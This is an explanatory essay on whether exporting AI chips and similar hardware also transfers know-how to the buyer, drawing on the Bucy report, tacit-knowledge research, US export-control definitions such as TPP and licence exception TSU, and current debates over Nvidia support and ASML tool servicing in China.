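# Do hardware exports carry know-how, or only the hardware?

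## What is sold when a chip is exported

Many of the exports that governments worry about (machine tools, jet engines, computers, semiconductors) take skill to run and far more skill to make. The seller often sends staff to install them, train the customer and carry out repairs. Economists and historians of technology have long asked how much of the supplier's know-how the buyer gains. Know-how is the practical ability to use, maintain, make or design something. People and organisations hold it, so a buyer can receive the product without it.

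Governments ask the same question for security reasons. The United States has controlled exports in peacetime since the Export Control Act of 1949, and *The Export Administration Act* (Fergusson, 2005) traces that law's history to the start of the Cold War. The controls cover "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military applications, and have included advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) since October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a widening effort since then to limit the computing power, or compute, that Chinese companies can obtain for AI. People on different sides of the debate over these restrictions disagree about what a buyer gets from a chip sale. Some think the buyer gets only compute. Others think the supplier's engineers and support also pass on skill, and still others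 think that sales keep a buyer dependent while bans push it to learn. These are all claims about what an order includes, so it helps to follow one order.

### From quotation to working cluster

Suppose a foreign cloud company orders 128 servers, each with eight AI chips, from an American supplier such as Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips. The order would follow the usual steps.

The buyer first receives boards, each carrying finished chips packaged with fast memory and mounted beside power circuits, heat sinks and network connectors. By running a board, the buyer can measure how fast the chips multiply matrices of a given size, how much power they draw and how they behave when hot, which it could previously only read about. Its engineers can also see how the supplier laid out the board, but not why the designers arranged each chip's billions of transistors as they did, or what sequence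 of exposures, gases and temperatures the factory used to make them. Nvidia itself does not have all of this knowledge, because contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, make its chips.

The boards come with a software stack, meaning the drivers, compilers and libraries that programmers use to control the chips. Nvidia builds its stack on a platform called CUDA and ships much of it as object code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. A good matrix multiplication library draws on skill its authors developed over years, and the buyer can use it on the first day without acquiring that skill. The buyer's programmers do learn to write for the stack. Some of what they learn, such as how to split a job over a thousand processors, would also be useful on another company's chips, but knowing the quirks of particular libraries would not.

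Documentation adds less than one might expect, because suppliers publish many of their manuals and tuning guides, and competitors can read them without buying a chip. The sale gives the buyer a machine for testing what the manuals describe.

Technicians from the supplier or a local partner then mount the servers, connect power and cooling, cable the network and run everything at full load for days to expose weak parts. A cluster of 1,024 chips has thousands of connections, and one bad cable can slow a job that uses every chip. If the buyer's staff work beside the technicians, they can learn the order of the tests, what a failing link looks like in the logs and which warnings to ignore. If the technicians work alone, the buyer gets a working cluster but little of this know-how.

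The application engineer comes next. This is a supplier's engineer who helps a customer get its own work running well on the product. The engineer typically starts by running the customer's training program and looking for moments when chips sit idle. The chips may be waiting for results from their neighbours, in which case the engineer rearranges the program so that the chips calculate while data travels. Or the program may use 16-bit numbers for all its arithmetic when 8 bits would do for some of it. Nvidia's reported work with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek belongs to this step. The buyer can come away with faster code, which an engineer can deliver by email. Its staff can also learn to find the next bottleneck without help, but only if they take part in the search.

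Repairs and software updates continue for years after the sale. If the supplier replaces a dead board and takes the old one away, the buyer learns to trace a fault to a board but not what failed inside it. A supplier passes on much more know-how if it trains the buyer's technicians and sells them spare parts and diagnostic tools. Software updates mostly work like the original software, since the buyer receives the improvement but not the reasoning behind it.

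### Four kinds of know-how

The order involves four abilities that discussions of technology transfer often conflate: using a product, maintaining it, making it and designing it. An organization can have one without another. An airline can fly a jet expertly without being able to make a turbine blade, and a chip factory can print a design that none of its staff could have drawn.

Selling chips passes on the know-how to use them, because a customer whose chips sit idle will not order more. The supplier therefore pays for manuals, courses and visits, and the buyer can practise every day on the chips it has bought. The supplier has mixed incentives to teach maintenance. It wants the cluster to run, but it also earns money from service contracts, which gives it reason to keep the deeper repairs to itself.

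The order does not require the seller to pass on know-how for making or designing chips. The buyer has no chip factory in which to practise making them, and the people who could teach it work for the foundry, the memory maker and the packaging firm, which are not parties to the sale. The seller does have design know-how, but protects it because its profits depend on it. A buyer may still try to recover some of it by taking the product apart. Using a chip can also teach a little about designing one. Programmers who know exactly where a chip stalls on their work know something about what a better chip would need, and they would learn more if an application engineer explained why it stalls. How much this helps is an empirical question, and probably depends on whether the buyer employs chip designers who can use the information.

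### What the written description leaves out

Codified knowledge is knowledge in manuals, papers, drawings or code, which anyone can copy without meeting the author. Tacit knowledge is the part of know-how that nobody has written down and that passes through practice and personal contact, such as an engineer's visit. The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a new, imported machine for blowing light bulbs that he had watched in Hungary. It failed for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany.

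*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, is the best-known field study of this idea. A TEA laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced one in 1970, and other laboratories set out to build their own. Collins interviewed the scientists and traced who had learned what from whom. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written descriptions alone, or with help only from a go-between who had never built one. The successful builders had been in contact with people whose lasers worked, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges, though such contact was not always enough.

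Some of the gap came from ordinary secrecy, since the laboratories were rivals and answered questions selectively. But part of it would have remained even if they had answered freely, because the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. For example, the leads between the capacitors and the electrodes had to be short. Circuit diagrams do not show the length of a lead, and some builders had short leads only because of where they happened to put the parts.

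This applies only partly to chips, for two reasons. First, Collins studied how people built the laser when it was new and its own inventors understood it poorly. Companies later sold TEA lasers commercially, so their builders must have learned to specify much that had been tacit. Second, the laser case has no real counterpart to software. Programmers can put the result of their skill into a library that runs the same way for everyone, but physicists had no comparable way to send colleagues the knack of aligning electrodes. It therefore seems likely that codified products carry more of the benefit of skill for AI chips than they did for lasers, while the ability to produce such results still passes mainly between people.

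Buyers also differ in how much they can learn, so two companies that place the same order and get the same support can gain quite different amounts of know-how. In a 1990 article, the American management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term "absorptive capacity" for an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows. A company that has trained large models before will understand an application engineer's fix at once and reuse it, while a newcomer may learn only that the program now runs faster. The most skilled buyers may not gain the most from an engineer's visit, however, because they have the least left to learn from it.

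### How US law divides the order

American export rules divide the order in a similar way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers them, defines the classes in its *Definitions of Terms*. A commodity is any article, material or supply other than software and technology. Software is a collection of programs in some tangible medium. Technology is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance or repair of an item, and it can take any form, including conversation and what a visitor learns by looking. The control list uses the letter A for equipment and components, D for software and E for technology. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) directs exporters to entries 3D001 and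 3E001 for the associated software and technology.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 defined technology as information and know-how "but not the goods themselves" (Overly 1985, *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979*). J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, who had chaired a Defense Department task force on exports, influenced this distinction. He held that a product is the end result of technology, not technology itself. His task force still wanted strict control over some products, as well as over design and manufacturing information. These products were key production and test equipment, and products that come with sophisticated information on operation, application or maintenance. An AI server that comes with application engineers fits the last category fairly well.

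US export rules cover technology however it is transferred. In a speech, *The Experience of One Nation that has Implemented Intangible Transfer Controls* (2000), Karen Day, then the chief counsel for export administration at the Commerce Department, explained that a mailed drawing and a spoken explanation both count. If a chip company in the United States tells a foreign employee how a controlled process works, the rules treat this as an export to the employee's home country, called a "deemed export". The rules also cover training. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of Terms* (2019), the export takes place when and where the customer's engineers receive the technology, so the supplier can't avoid the controls by holding the course at its own headquarters.

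The legal terms match the four kinds of know-how fairly closely. In the regulations, "development" corresponds to designing and covers every stage before serial production. "Production" is making. "Use" combines using and maintaining, and consists of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Under an older official answer to exporters, in *deemed exports faqs*, information had to cover all six activities to count as "use" technology, so a foreign employee who learned to run and repair a machine but not to overhaul it had not received "use" technology.

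Chips are of little use to a buyer without instructions. The licence exception *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lets an exporter who has lawfully shipped a product also send, without a further licence, the minimum technology necessary to install, operate, check and repair it. The exporter may train the customer within the same limit and send the minimum operating software, in object code. Bug fixes may go to the original recipient if they do not add to what the software can do. The exception does not cover technology for development or production. It also omits overhaul and refurbishing, although both are part of "use". With a quotation, the exporter may send the data that normally accompany one, but nothing detailed enough for the customer to start production.

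So once a product has a licence, the know-how for using it and for everyday maintenance can be exported freely, but the know-how for making or designing it cannot. An application engineer's help is harder to classify. TSU permits "use" technology only so far as safe and *efficient* use of the product requires it. A week spent speeding up a customer's training program seems to go beyond that minimum, since the chips would run without it. But the engineer may be talking mostly about the customer's own program, and it is unclear whether advice about a program is information necessary for the use of a chip at all. The regulations also do not control published information, and much tuning advice is public. A supplier's lawyer could probably defend a good deal of ordinary support on one of these grounds.

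The controls on technology are also narrower than they first look because they apply only to technology "required" for a controlled product. BIS defines that as the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. Its example is a product that needs a licence at 400 MHz and above. If techniques A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes it past 400, then only D and E count as required. The controls therefore don't cover general competence, which makes up most of absorptive capacity. BIS does recognise that buyers differ in competence. It has a separate term, "build-to-print technology", for drawings from which an "inherently capable" maker could produce a part with no help from the supplier and no insight into the design.

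Controls on goods, software and technology do not cover a person who simply turns up and works. A separate section of the eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, does. U.S. persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. They need a licence to support work on nuclear explosives, missiles or chemical and biological weapons in the places the section lists, or to support military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist such work. U.S. persons also need a licence to ship or service foreign-made items for use at advanced chip plants belonging to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. This chip rule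 covers American expertise even when no American product is involved. It exempts individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries, provided that no company from an embargoed country or Macau holds a majority stake. In practice, it therefore applies mainly to Americans who work for Chinese firms or others based outside the United States and those partner countries.

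That section's list does not include helping an ordinary commercial customer train an AI model. An American engineer needs no licence under it to tune a training program for an internet company in an embargoed country, but would need one to do the same work for a military-intelligence unit. BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

### Measuring the goods

For the chips themselves the regulations use a number, total processing performance or TPP. BIS defines it as

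TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers and add a third), in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the larger number in the multiplication. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest counts, and the exporter adds up all the processing units on the chip. BIS also uses a companion measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic.

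Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its H200 chip, but that speed is for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros. The rules count only the speed on dense data, which is half as high, about 990 trillion, and gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. (BIS (2026) cites the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000, the limit for case-by-case review of sales to China.) For a server, exporters add up the TPP of its chips, according to the application instructions that CustomsMobile reproduces, so each eight-chip server has a TPP of about 127,000 and the whole order of 128 servers has about 16.2 million. One test in the rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million.

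TPP measures a chip's rated speed, which can be very different from effective compute, the amount a buyer gets from its chips after accounting for utilisation and training efficiency. An application engineer might help the cloud company raise its cluster's average speed from 30 per cent of the rated speed, where it was when the technicians left, to 45 per cent. That would add as much working compute as 512 more chips running at the old rate, without changing the order's TPP of 16.2 million.

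## The view that a sale moves only the hardware

The serious version of the view that a sale moves only the hardware is that a product sold without teaching does not enable its buyer to design or make such products, so the seller's country keeps that ability no matter how many it ships. Hardly anyone thinks a buyer learns nothing from a machine it uses every day. Anyone who accepts the view will be content to measure the hardware, as TPP does.

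### The Bucy report

The classic statement of this view is *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. It is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, who chaired the task force that wrote it. The task force thought that since about 1970, Communist countries had shifted from relying on imported products to seeking the Western know-how to make their own.

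Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered more to national security than anything else a company might export. They described this know-how as "hard earned and hard learned" detail. They thought a supplier was unlikely to pass it on by accident but could teach it.

The task force therefore distinguished active from passive transfer. In active transfer, the supplier teaches the buyer, typically over several years, as the buyer asks for specific information, applies it and returns with new questions. In passive transfer, the buyer learns only from a product or from information the supplier has already made widely available. The subcommittees ranked 17 ways of transferring technology from most to least effective and rated each for all four industries.

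| Place | Mechanism | Rating in the four industries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turnkey factories (the supplier builds the plant and hands it over ready to run) | High in all |
| 2 | Licences with extensive teaching | High in all |
| 3 | Joint ventures | High in all |
| 4 | Technical exchange with ongoing contact | High in all |
| 5 | Training in high-technology areas | High in most |
| 6 | Processing equipment with know-how | Mixed |
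| 7 | Engineering documents and technical data | Mixed |
| 8 | Consulting | Mixed |
| 9 | Licences with know-how | Mixed |
| 10 | Documented proposals | Mixed |
| 11 | Processing equipment without know-how | Mixed |
| 12 | Commercial visits | Low, or low to medium |
| 13 | Licences without know-how | Low in all |
| 14 | Products without maintenance and operating data | Low in all |
| 15 | Undocumented proposals | Low in all |
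| 16 | Commercial literature | Low in all |
| 17 | Trade exhibits | Low in all |

Licences rank second, ninth and thirteenth in this list. They have the same legal form and differ only in how much teaching comes with them. A bare patent licence gives a company permission to make something, and the task force noted that companies often bought one only after they had worked out the product for themselves. Processing equipment, the machines a factory uses to make its products, ranks sixth when the supplier includes the know-how and eleventh when it doesn't. If the ranking is right, most of what the buyer learns comes from the teaching.

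Plain product sales rank fourteenth, just above undocumented proposals and sales brochures. All four subcommittees, including the one on semiconductors, rated them low, and the task force recommended that the government stop controlling mechanisms in this lowest group.

The task force gave two main reasons for expecting products to transfer so little know-how. It thought that a buyer could rarely discover current design and manufacturing methods by taking a product apart, and that any know-how sent with a complex product would usually be dated, because it came from the years when the supplier was designing that product. It conceded that passive transfer helps somewhat by showing a lagging country which approaches have worked, so that the country can concentrate its effort there. But the country still has to do the development work. It could also learn much about which approaches have worked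 from a trade fair or a product announcement, without buying anything.

### Judging a product by what it does

The task force took this to mean that officials could judge a finished product solely by its "intrinsic utility", the capability it gives the user, without asking what the buyer's engineers might learn from it. It also wanted officials to give less weight to the buyer's promises about use, because a computer that can help design missiles can do so whatever the buyer promises.

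The proposal was partly meant to save effort. The Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence applications a day, of which 20 to 25 concerned Communist countries, and officials gave product sales as much attention as factory deals. The task force wanted officials to ask whether each product had significant military utility in itself, whether it provided a critical manufacturing capability, and whether the supplier would actively transfer technology. They would also ask whether the technology was in a form useful for design or manufacturing, and whether it was changing fast. The task force's members expected most commercial sales to pass quickly, and accepted that some undesirable technology would get through.

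Even equipment that the task force wanted to control tightly can fail this test. The task force didn't think that "keystone equipment", such as a computer-controlled machine that supplies the one missing step in a production line, would teach the buyer how to design the product or even fully understand the manufacturing process. It wanted to control this equipment because one such machine might be all that an otherwise capable country needed to start mass production.

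The hardware-only view does not settle whether a country should sell its chips. Someone who holds it can favour sales because buying chips won't teach the buyer to make them, or oppose sales because a large cluster is dangerous even if the buyer learns nothing from it. Limits based on TPP apply the same logic as the intrinsic utility test, since they depend on what a chip can compute and not on what a customer might learn from it.

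The 1979 Export Administration Act explicitly endorsed the task force's call to shift controls from end products to know-how, keystone equipment and turnkey plants, according to Wallerstein and Snyder in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*. Officials found it easier to add controls on know-how than to lift controls on products. The Pentagon's first list of critical technologies, published in October 1980, included videodisk recording and polymeric materials. Thane Gustafson of the research organisation RAND remarked in *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981) that the whole Commerce Department could not have administered controls based on the list. By 1984 the rules on technical data were broader than those on goods. Cinquegrana and Shepherd (1984), in *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information*, pointed out that a company might therefore need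 a licence to send know-how abroad but not to send the product it made with that know-how. By then the Reagan administration had widened controls on both technologies and end products.

### Why imitation may have become harder

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made the argument more generally in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), an article in *International Security*. They argued that as weapons have become more complex, latecomers gain less from copying what the leaders paid to invent, an advantage that many scholars of international relations had assumed. A modern fighter has to combine stealth, engines, sensors and software, and a small error in one can spoil the others. Much of the knowledge needed to combine them is tacit and spread across large organisations. They contrasted Germany, which soon built battleships to match Britain's before the First World War, with China, which struggled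 to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive espionage.

The Bucy task force argued that a product teaches little. Gilli and Gilli went further, holding that even stolen plans are not enough to make a modern weapon without an industrial and scientific base that took others decades to build. If so, a customer who has bought only the product and its manual is far from being able to make one. Leading AI chips resemble modern weapons in this respect, since few if any companies have all the skills needed to make one.

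However, their argument is about weapons that match the best. A country can learn a good deal without matching the leader, and a somewhat worse chip may be good enough if the country can make many of them. We also can't tell from complexity alone how much a particular sale helps a country that already has most of the necessary industry.

Others had made similar points about the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, reviewed the Bucy report in *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979). It quoted Herbert Fusfeld, research director of the mining company Kennecott Copper, who compared technology transfer to an organ transplant, in which the new part has to be compatible with the body and connected to everything around it. OTA also cited testimony that the Western-built Volga car plant had not revolutionised the Soviet car industry, and that Soviet officials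 were negotiating with Western firms to modernise other plants. If buyers can fail to build on a whole factory, which is first on the task force's list, they seem unlikely to gain much from a product, which is fourteenth.

Gustafson agreed that imports had done little for innovation in the Soviet Union's lagging civilian industries, but he thought its military industries, which already had strong skills, could learn from foreign technology quite well. The task force had acknowledged that the buyer matters, listing clear goals, competent staff and adequate infrastructure as conditions for active transfer to work, and it judged that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe met them. But its ranking gives each mechanism only one rating per industry, whoever the buyer is, so it leaves out differences in buyers' absorptive capacity.

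### Why chips can be withheld and knowledge cannot

The task force warned that releasing know-how is irreversible. A government can't recall an explanation, and the buyer can build on it for years. But the seller of a machine can refuse to ship another, and the buyer can't copy the machine the way it would copy a drawing.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues applied this contrast to AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. People can share data and algorithms as files or ideas and still have them, but chips are physical, so a chip in one data centre is not available to another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that governments can detect large amounts of compute, exclude people from it and measure it, and that a few companies dominate the supply chain. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI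 work can therefore control chips more easily than ideas.

Quantity also matters more for hardware than for know-how. A customer gains little from learning the same training method twice, but a customer with 1,024 chips gains a great deal from another 1,024. OTA made a similar point in 1979, noting that selling 5,000 computers differs in kind as well as amount from selling five. This suits export controls, since officials can count chips.

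Sastry, Heim and colleagues share the task force's premise that hardware and know-how can travel separately, but it leads to nearly opposite policies. The task force would have lifted controls on most products to guard know-how, whereas compute controls restrict the product because so much of the know-how can no longer be controlled. I think the policies differ mostly because the circumstances do. In 1976 a few firms held the know-how that worried the Pentagon, and it usually left the country through a deliberate deal. Much of the know-how for training AI models is in published papers and open code, while the best chips are scarce. The intrinsic utility test would also justify controls on a product as powerful as a large AI cluster.

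This argument is about what governments can control, and it doesn't establish that chip sales carry no know-how. It could be right and sales could still carry know-how, in which case a sale would provide compute that the government could have withheld, along with skill that it can never take back.

Second, know-how can partly replace hardware. OTA noted that advances in mathematical programming let less powerful computers do certain calculations, and suggested that controls on computer hardware might therefore lose some of their value. The same applies to AI chips, since border officials cannot measure the effective compute a buyer gains from better tuning.

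Hardware has also been harder to monitor than the argument implies. In the 1970s the US government let American companies sell large computers to the Soviet bloc if they kept staff on site and reported each month on how the customer was using the machine. The task force thought sellers had little reason to report their own customers. At the Kama River truck plant, the supplier's reports reached the Commerce Department as huge computer printouts, and OTA had good reason to believe that officials only spot-checked them. Still, officials could at least monitor a machine, and they have no equivalent way to monitor the skill a programmer takes home.

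### How much weight the ranking can bear

The Bucy report's ranking is a set of expert opinions. The task force called it "obviously arbitrary" and warned against treating it as strictly quantitative. Its members did not follow a sample of exports to see which buyers later made competing products. They were impressed that the four subcommittees agreed so closely, and that the order of effectiveness matched the order of supplier activity. But the subcommittees had no separate measure of effectiveness. If their members already believed that technology is transferred mainly through teaching, they would have put the mechanisms with the most teaching at the top, and we could learn little from the match. The subcommittees' agreement is still some evidence, because their members knew from experience how hard their own processes were to pass on.

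Many of the people who made the ranking also had a commercial interest in it. Employees of industrial firms held six of the task force's 15 seats, alongside officials from the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the CIA and the White House, but they held 22 of the 29 seats on the subcommittees that did the ranking. Their employers included Boeing, Hewlett-Packard and Intel. Many of these companies would have benefited from quicker approval of product exports. It's less obvious why they would also want the government to restrict licences and turnkey factories, which companies could sell for large sums. One possible reason is that in three of the four industries the task force found companies selling know-how that their competitors regarded as proprietary, and an established company might well want the government to stop its rivals from doing this. The recommendations therefore suited firms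 that made their money from products, although that doesn't make the recommendations wrong. OTA's review is not a fully independent check, because it summarised the ranking without testing it. Charles Phipps of Texas Instruments, who had chaired the semiconductor subcommittee, also sat on OTA's advisory panel, though OTA took sole responsibility for its conclusions.

The low rating covers only products sold without maintenance and operating data, so it does not apply to an order for AI servers that includes an application engineer.

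Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "technology". *Strategic technology transfer to the Soviet Union*, a journal article from Texas Instruments in the same period, counts only design and manufacturing know-how as technology. By that definition, a sale could greatly improve a customer's skill in using a product and still transfer no technology.

In its discussion of computers, the task force wrote that "the mere presence of large computer installations transfers know-how in software." It added that such installations train programmers and technicians, whom a government can move to military work, and that no safeguard could prevent this. OTA agreed that all computer sales carried this risk. Large computers are probably the closest thing in the Bucy report to AI chips, and the task force thought that using them did pass on valuable know-how.

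For AI, this exception may matter more than the rule. By using the chips, buyers might learn how to train and run AI models, and the models are the main concern for many people who want controls. A chip is a finished product of the semiconductor industry, but an AI company uses it to make something else, so for that company it is closer to processing equipment. On that reading, a sale of bare AI chips would rank eleventh on the task force's list, not fourteenth, and a sale with real teaching would rank sixth.

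## The view that know-how moves with the support

People who think that know-how moves with the support mostly accept that a product on its own teaches its buyer little. They point out that suppliers rarely sell complex products without support. The buyer of a jet engine or a computing cluster also gets manuals, courses, visits and someone to call, and on this view the buyer gains the skill through these.

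The Bucy task force ranked plain product sales near the bottom of its list of transfer mechanisms, but it named products sold with extensive operating, application or maintenance information as one of the three kinds of export that most needed control. The Defense Science Board report explains that such information contains elements of the supplier's design and manufacturing know-how, and that suppliers often include it when they sell computers and jet engines. Officials were already worried about this. When they let a company sell sensitive equipment to a Communist country, they sometimes required it to keep maintenance based in the United States if the procedures involved know-how.

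Congress copied the three categories almost word for word into the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, as priorities for the Pentagon's list of critical technologies. It added two tests. The controlled countries must not already have the item, and getting it must allow a significant advance in one of their military systems.

### Asking, applying and asking again

In active transfer, each answer leads the buyer to a new question. This exchange usually involves proprietary information, and the task force expected it to continue until the buyer could demonstrate the ability it wanted.

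At the cloud company with 1,024 AI chips, for example, the programmers might ask why their training program reaches only 30 per cent of the rated speed. The application engineer shows them how to make the chips calculate while data travels. The program speeds up but now sometimes runs out of memory, because it has to hold data that is still in transit, so the programmers ask about memory. A month earlier, the answer would have meant little to them, and the engineer would have had no reason to give it. A manual is a poor substitute for this exchange, probably because its author can't know which problem a given reader will run into next.

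The task force's three conditions for transferring know-how (clear goals, competent staff and adequate infrastructure) are more demanding than they sound. The buyer must commit enough resources to its goal. The competent staff must apply the new knowledge themselves, so employing experts but sending other people to the meetings does not help. The infrastructure must be able to supply parts, instruments and manufacturing equipment.

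A leading Chinese AI company clearly meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what it wants to learn. It would need a factory full of equipment to learn to make advanced chips, and export controls deny China the best of that equipment. But learning to train large models mainly requires a large cluster, which the sale provides. The chips and the support are therefore more useful to a learner together than separately, so an official who assesses them one at a time will underrate an order that includes both.

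However, the task force was mostly describing deals meant to teach. A chip supplier wants its customer's cluster to run well. Its engineers may stop helping once the cluster does, which could be long before the customer can do the same work alone.

### Why both sides learn

Economists had long known that factories make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. In *Learning by Using* (1982), the American economist Nathan Rosenberg drew attention to learning that happens after the product has left the factory. For example, after airlines had used a given jet engine for a decade, its maintenance cost only about 30 per cent of what it had at first, because they had become better at it. Makers learn from use too. Bell Laboratories admitted that it had underestimated how hard its electronic telephone exchanges would be to program, and it could remove the last faults only by letting the exchanges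 handle real calls. In *Rosenberg's "Learning by Using" and Technology Diffusion*, Toshihiko Mukoyama later modelled mathematically how a producer keeps improving its machines by learning from its users' experience.

*How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, a small study by Eric von Hippel and Marcie Tyre (1995), shows how the two kinds of learning meet. It examined two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed to assemble circuit boards in its own factories. Users had found 27 problems serious enough to repair, and 22 of them had surprised both the users and the developers. One machine used a camera to find metal patterns on each board, and in the factory it sometimes failed. The developers visited and found that it couldn't detect the patterns on light yellow boards. The factory had sent them only green samples, and nobody had thought to mention that colours varied. For 10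 of the 22 surprises, the developers already had the relevant information but hadn't seen that it mattered.

In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), von Hippel, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, explained why neither side can easily do such work alone. He called information "sticky" if it is costly to move, and measured stickiness by the extra spending needed to get it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends on the people as well as the information. It is higher when the buyer has little absorptive capacity or the supplier charges for its secrets. The costs can be large even when both sides cooperate fully. The economist David Teece studied 26 international technology transfers and found that passing on and absorbing the know-how took an average of 19 per cent of total project costs, ranging from 2 to 59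 per cent.

Von Hippel argued that when a problem requires sticky information from two places, the work will tend to move back and forth between them. Tyre and von Hippel counted these moves for 27 failures in circuit-board equipment and found an average of about two per failure, and as many as seven. The engineers drove for two or three hours between laboratory and plant because they could not tell in advance which facts about the plant would matter, and describing the whole plant to the laboratory would have taken far more effort. Advocates of the support view can say that an application engineer and a customer are in the same position. Neither can solve the problem without the other, so each sees some of what the other knows.

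This is good evidence that joint problem-solving is often necessary, but weaker evidence about how much skill it transfers, because the machines' developers and users worked for the same company. They had no commercial reason to hide anything from each other, unlike Nvidia and a customer that may be designing its own chips.

Von Hippel's theory also gives a reason to expect less transfer. Work moves back and forth because passing on a result is easier than passing on the skill behind it. In his example, an artist can tell a paint maker exactly which green she wants, and the maker can send it to her, without either learning the other's craft. Similarly, an application engineer can email a customer faster code without teaching the customer how to write it.

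Suppliers also have an incentive to make visits unnecessary, since many customers ask them the same questions. Makers of custom chips used to go through several rounds of prototypes with each customer. Later they put what a designer needed to know about their factories into design software, which let customers design their own circuits without learning how to run a chip factory. Nvidia's libraries do something similar for AI programmers. If von Hippel is right, support should teach customers most where the supplier hasn't yet put what it knows into software. For AI chips, that probably means new models, very large clusters and unusual programs.

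### What a government cannot take back

The task force's strongest reason for guarding know-how was that its release is irreversible. It also thought the recipient's gains would spread, because a country that keeps practising one technology builds up suppliers, instruments and skilled people that help it with others, and gets better at absorbing any later advance it can obtain.

A chip loses value from the day it arrives. Newer chips overtake it, parts fail, and the supplier can stop sending updates. Suppose that the cloud company learns to do for itself the tuning that made its cluster half as fast again. If it later owns 10,000 chips, the same skill is worth another 5,000, even if some of them come from a different supplier, provided that the skill carries over. If the United States then banned further sales, the company would still get half as much again from every chip it could find.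 (The skill would be worth nothing if it could find none, so controls on hardware limit what a buyer can do with know-how it already has.)

A government can't take know-how back, but the advantage it gives may not last. The task force sketched a graph on which a country with teachers advances faster than an equally capable country without them, but both advance. It described a technological lead as "extremely perishable". By teaching, the supplier therefore saves the buyer the time it would have needed to work things out alone. If the buyer's engineers would have found a trick in three months, withholding it gains at most three months. Three months could still matter in AI, but it is much less than "irreversible" suggests.

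Some skills also lose their value, such as knowing the quirks of a software library that the supplier has since rewritten. The irreversibility argument is strongest for general competence, such as the ability to find out why a thousand chips are running slowly. US technology controls mostly don't cover this kind of know-how.

### Who makes the argument now

American officials and analysts now apply this view mostly to chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but it has several hundred older ones that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Under US rules introduced from October 2022, American companies stopped servicing equipment at advanced Chinese chip factories, both on site and remotely. In March 2024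 Alan Estevez, then head of export controls at the Commerce Department, said Washington was asking allies to stop servicing some tools too, Reuters reported.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on export controls at the White House, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that allied companies still had staff at advanced Chinese chip factories, including those of SMIC and Huawei. He said their presence helped the factories maintain and upgrade their chipmaking, and that allied tools and maintenance had helped them improve yields, the share of chips that work. In the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres recommended ending service on the DUV machines most useful for advanced chips, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban servicing of the most critical tools. On AI chips, John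 Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a letter the committee published in January 2026 that Nvidia's technical support had enabled DeepSeek to reach the frontier.

The arguments about chipmaking tools mix the claim that technicians keep the machines running with the claim that they teach the factory's staff. Fedasiuk and Torres rely almost entirely on the first. They note that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site, and warn that with this help China's machines could run indefinitely. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), another report by the House committee, likewise says that chip factories cannot keep their production lines competitive without a continuing relationship with the toolmakers.

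These points are in tension with the idea that support transfers lasting skill. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines working without ASML. If so, years of visits have not taught Chinese factories to maintain the machines themselves, at least for the harder repairs. A ban on servicing would hurt China because the know-how has stayed with ASML. McGuire's remark about yields is closer to a claim about teaching, but he does not separate what the technicians contributed from what the new machines did.

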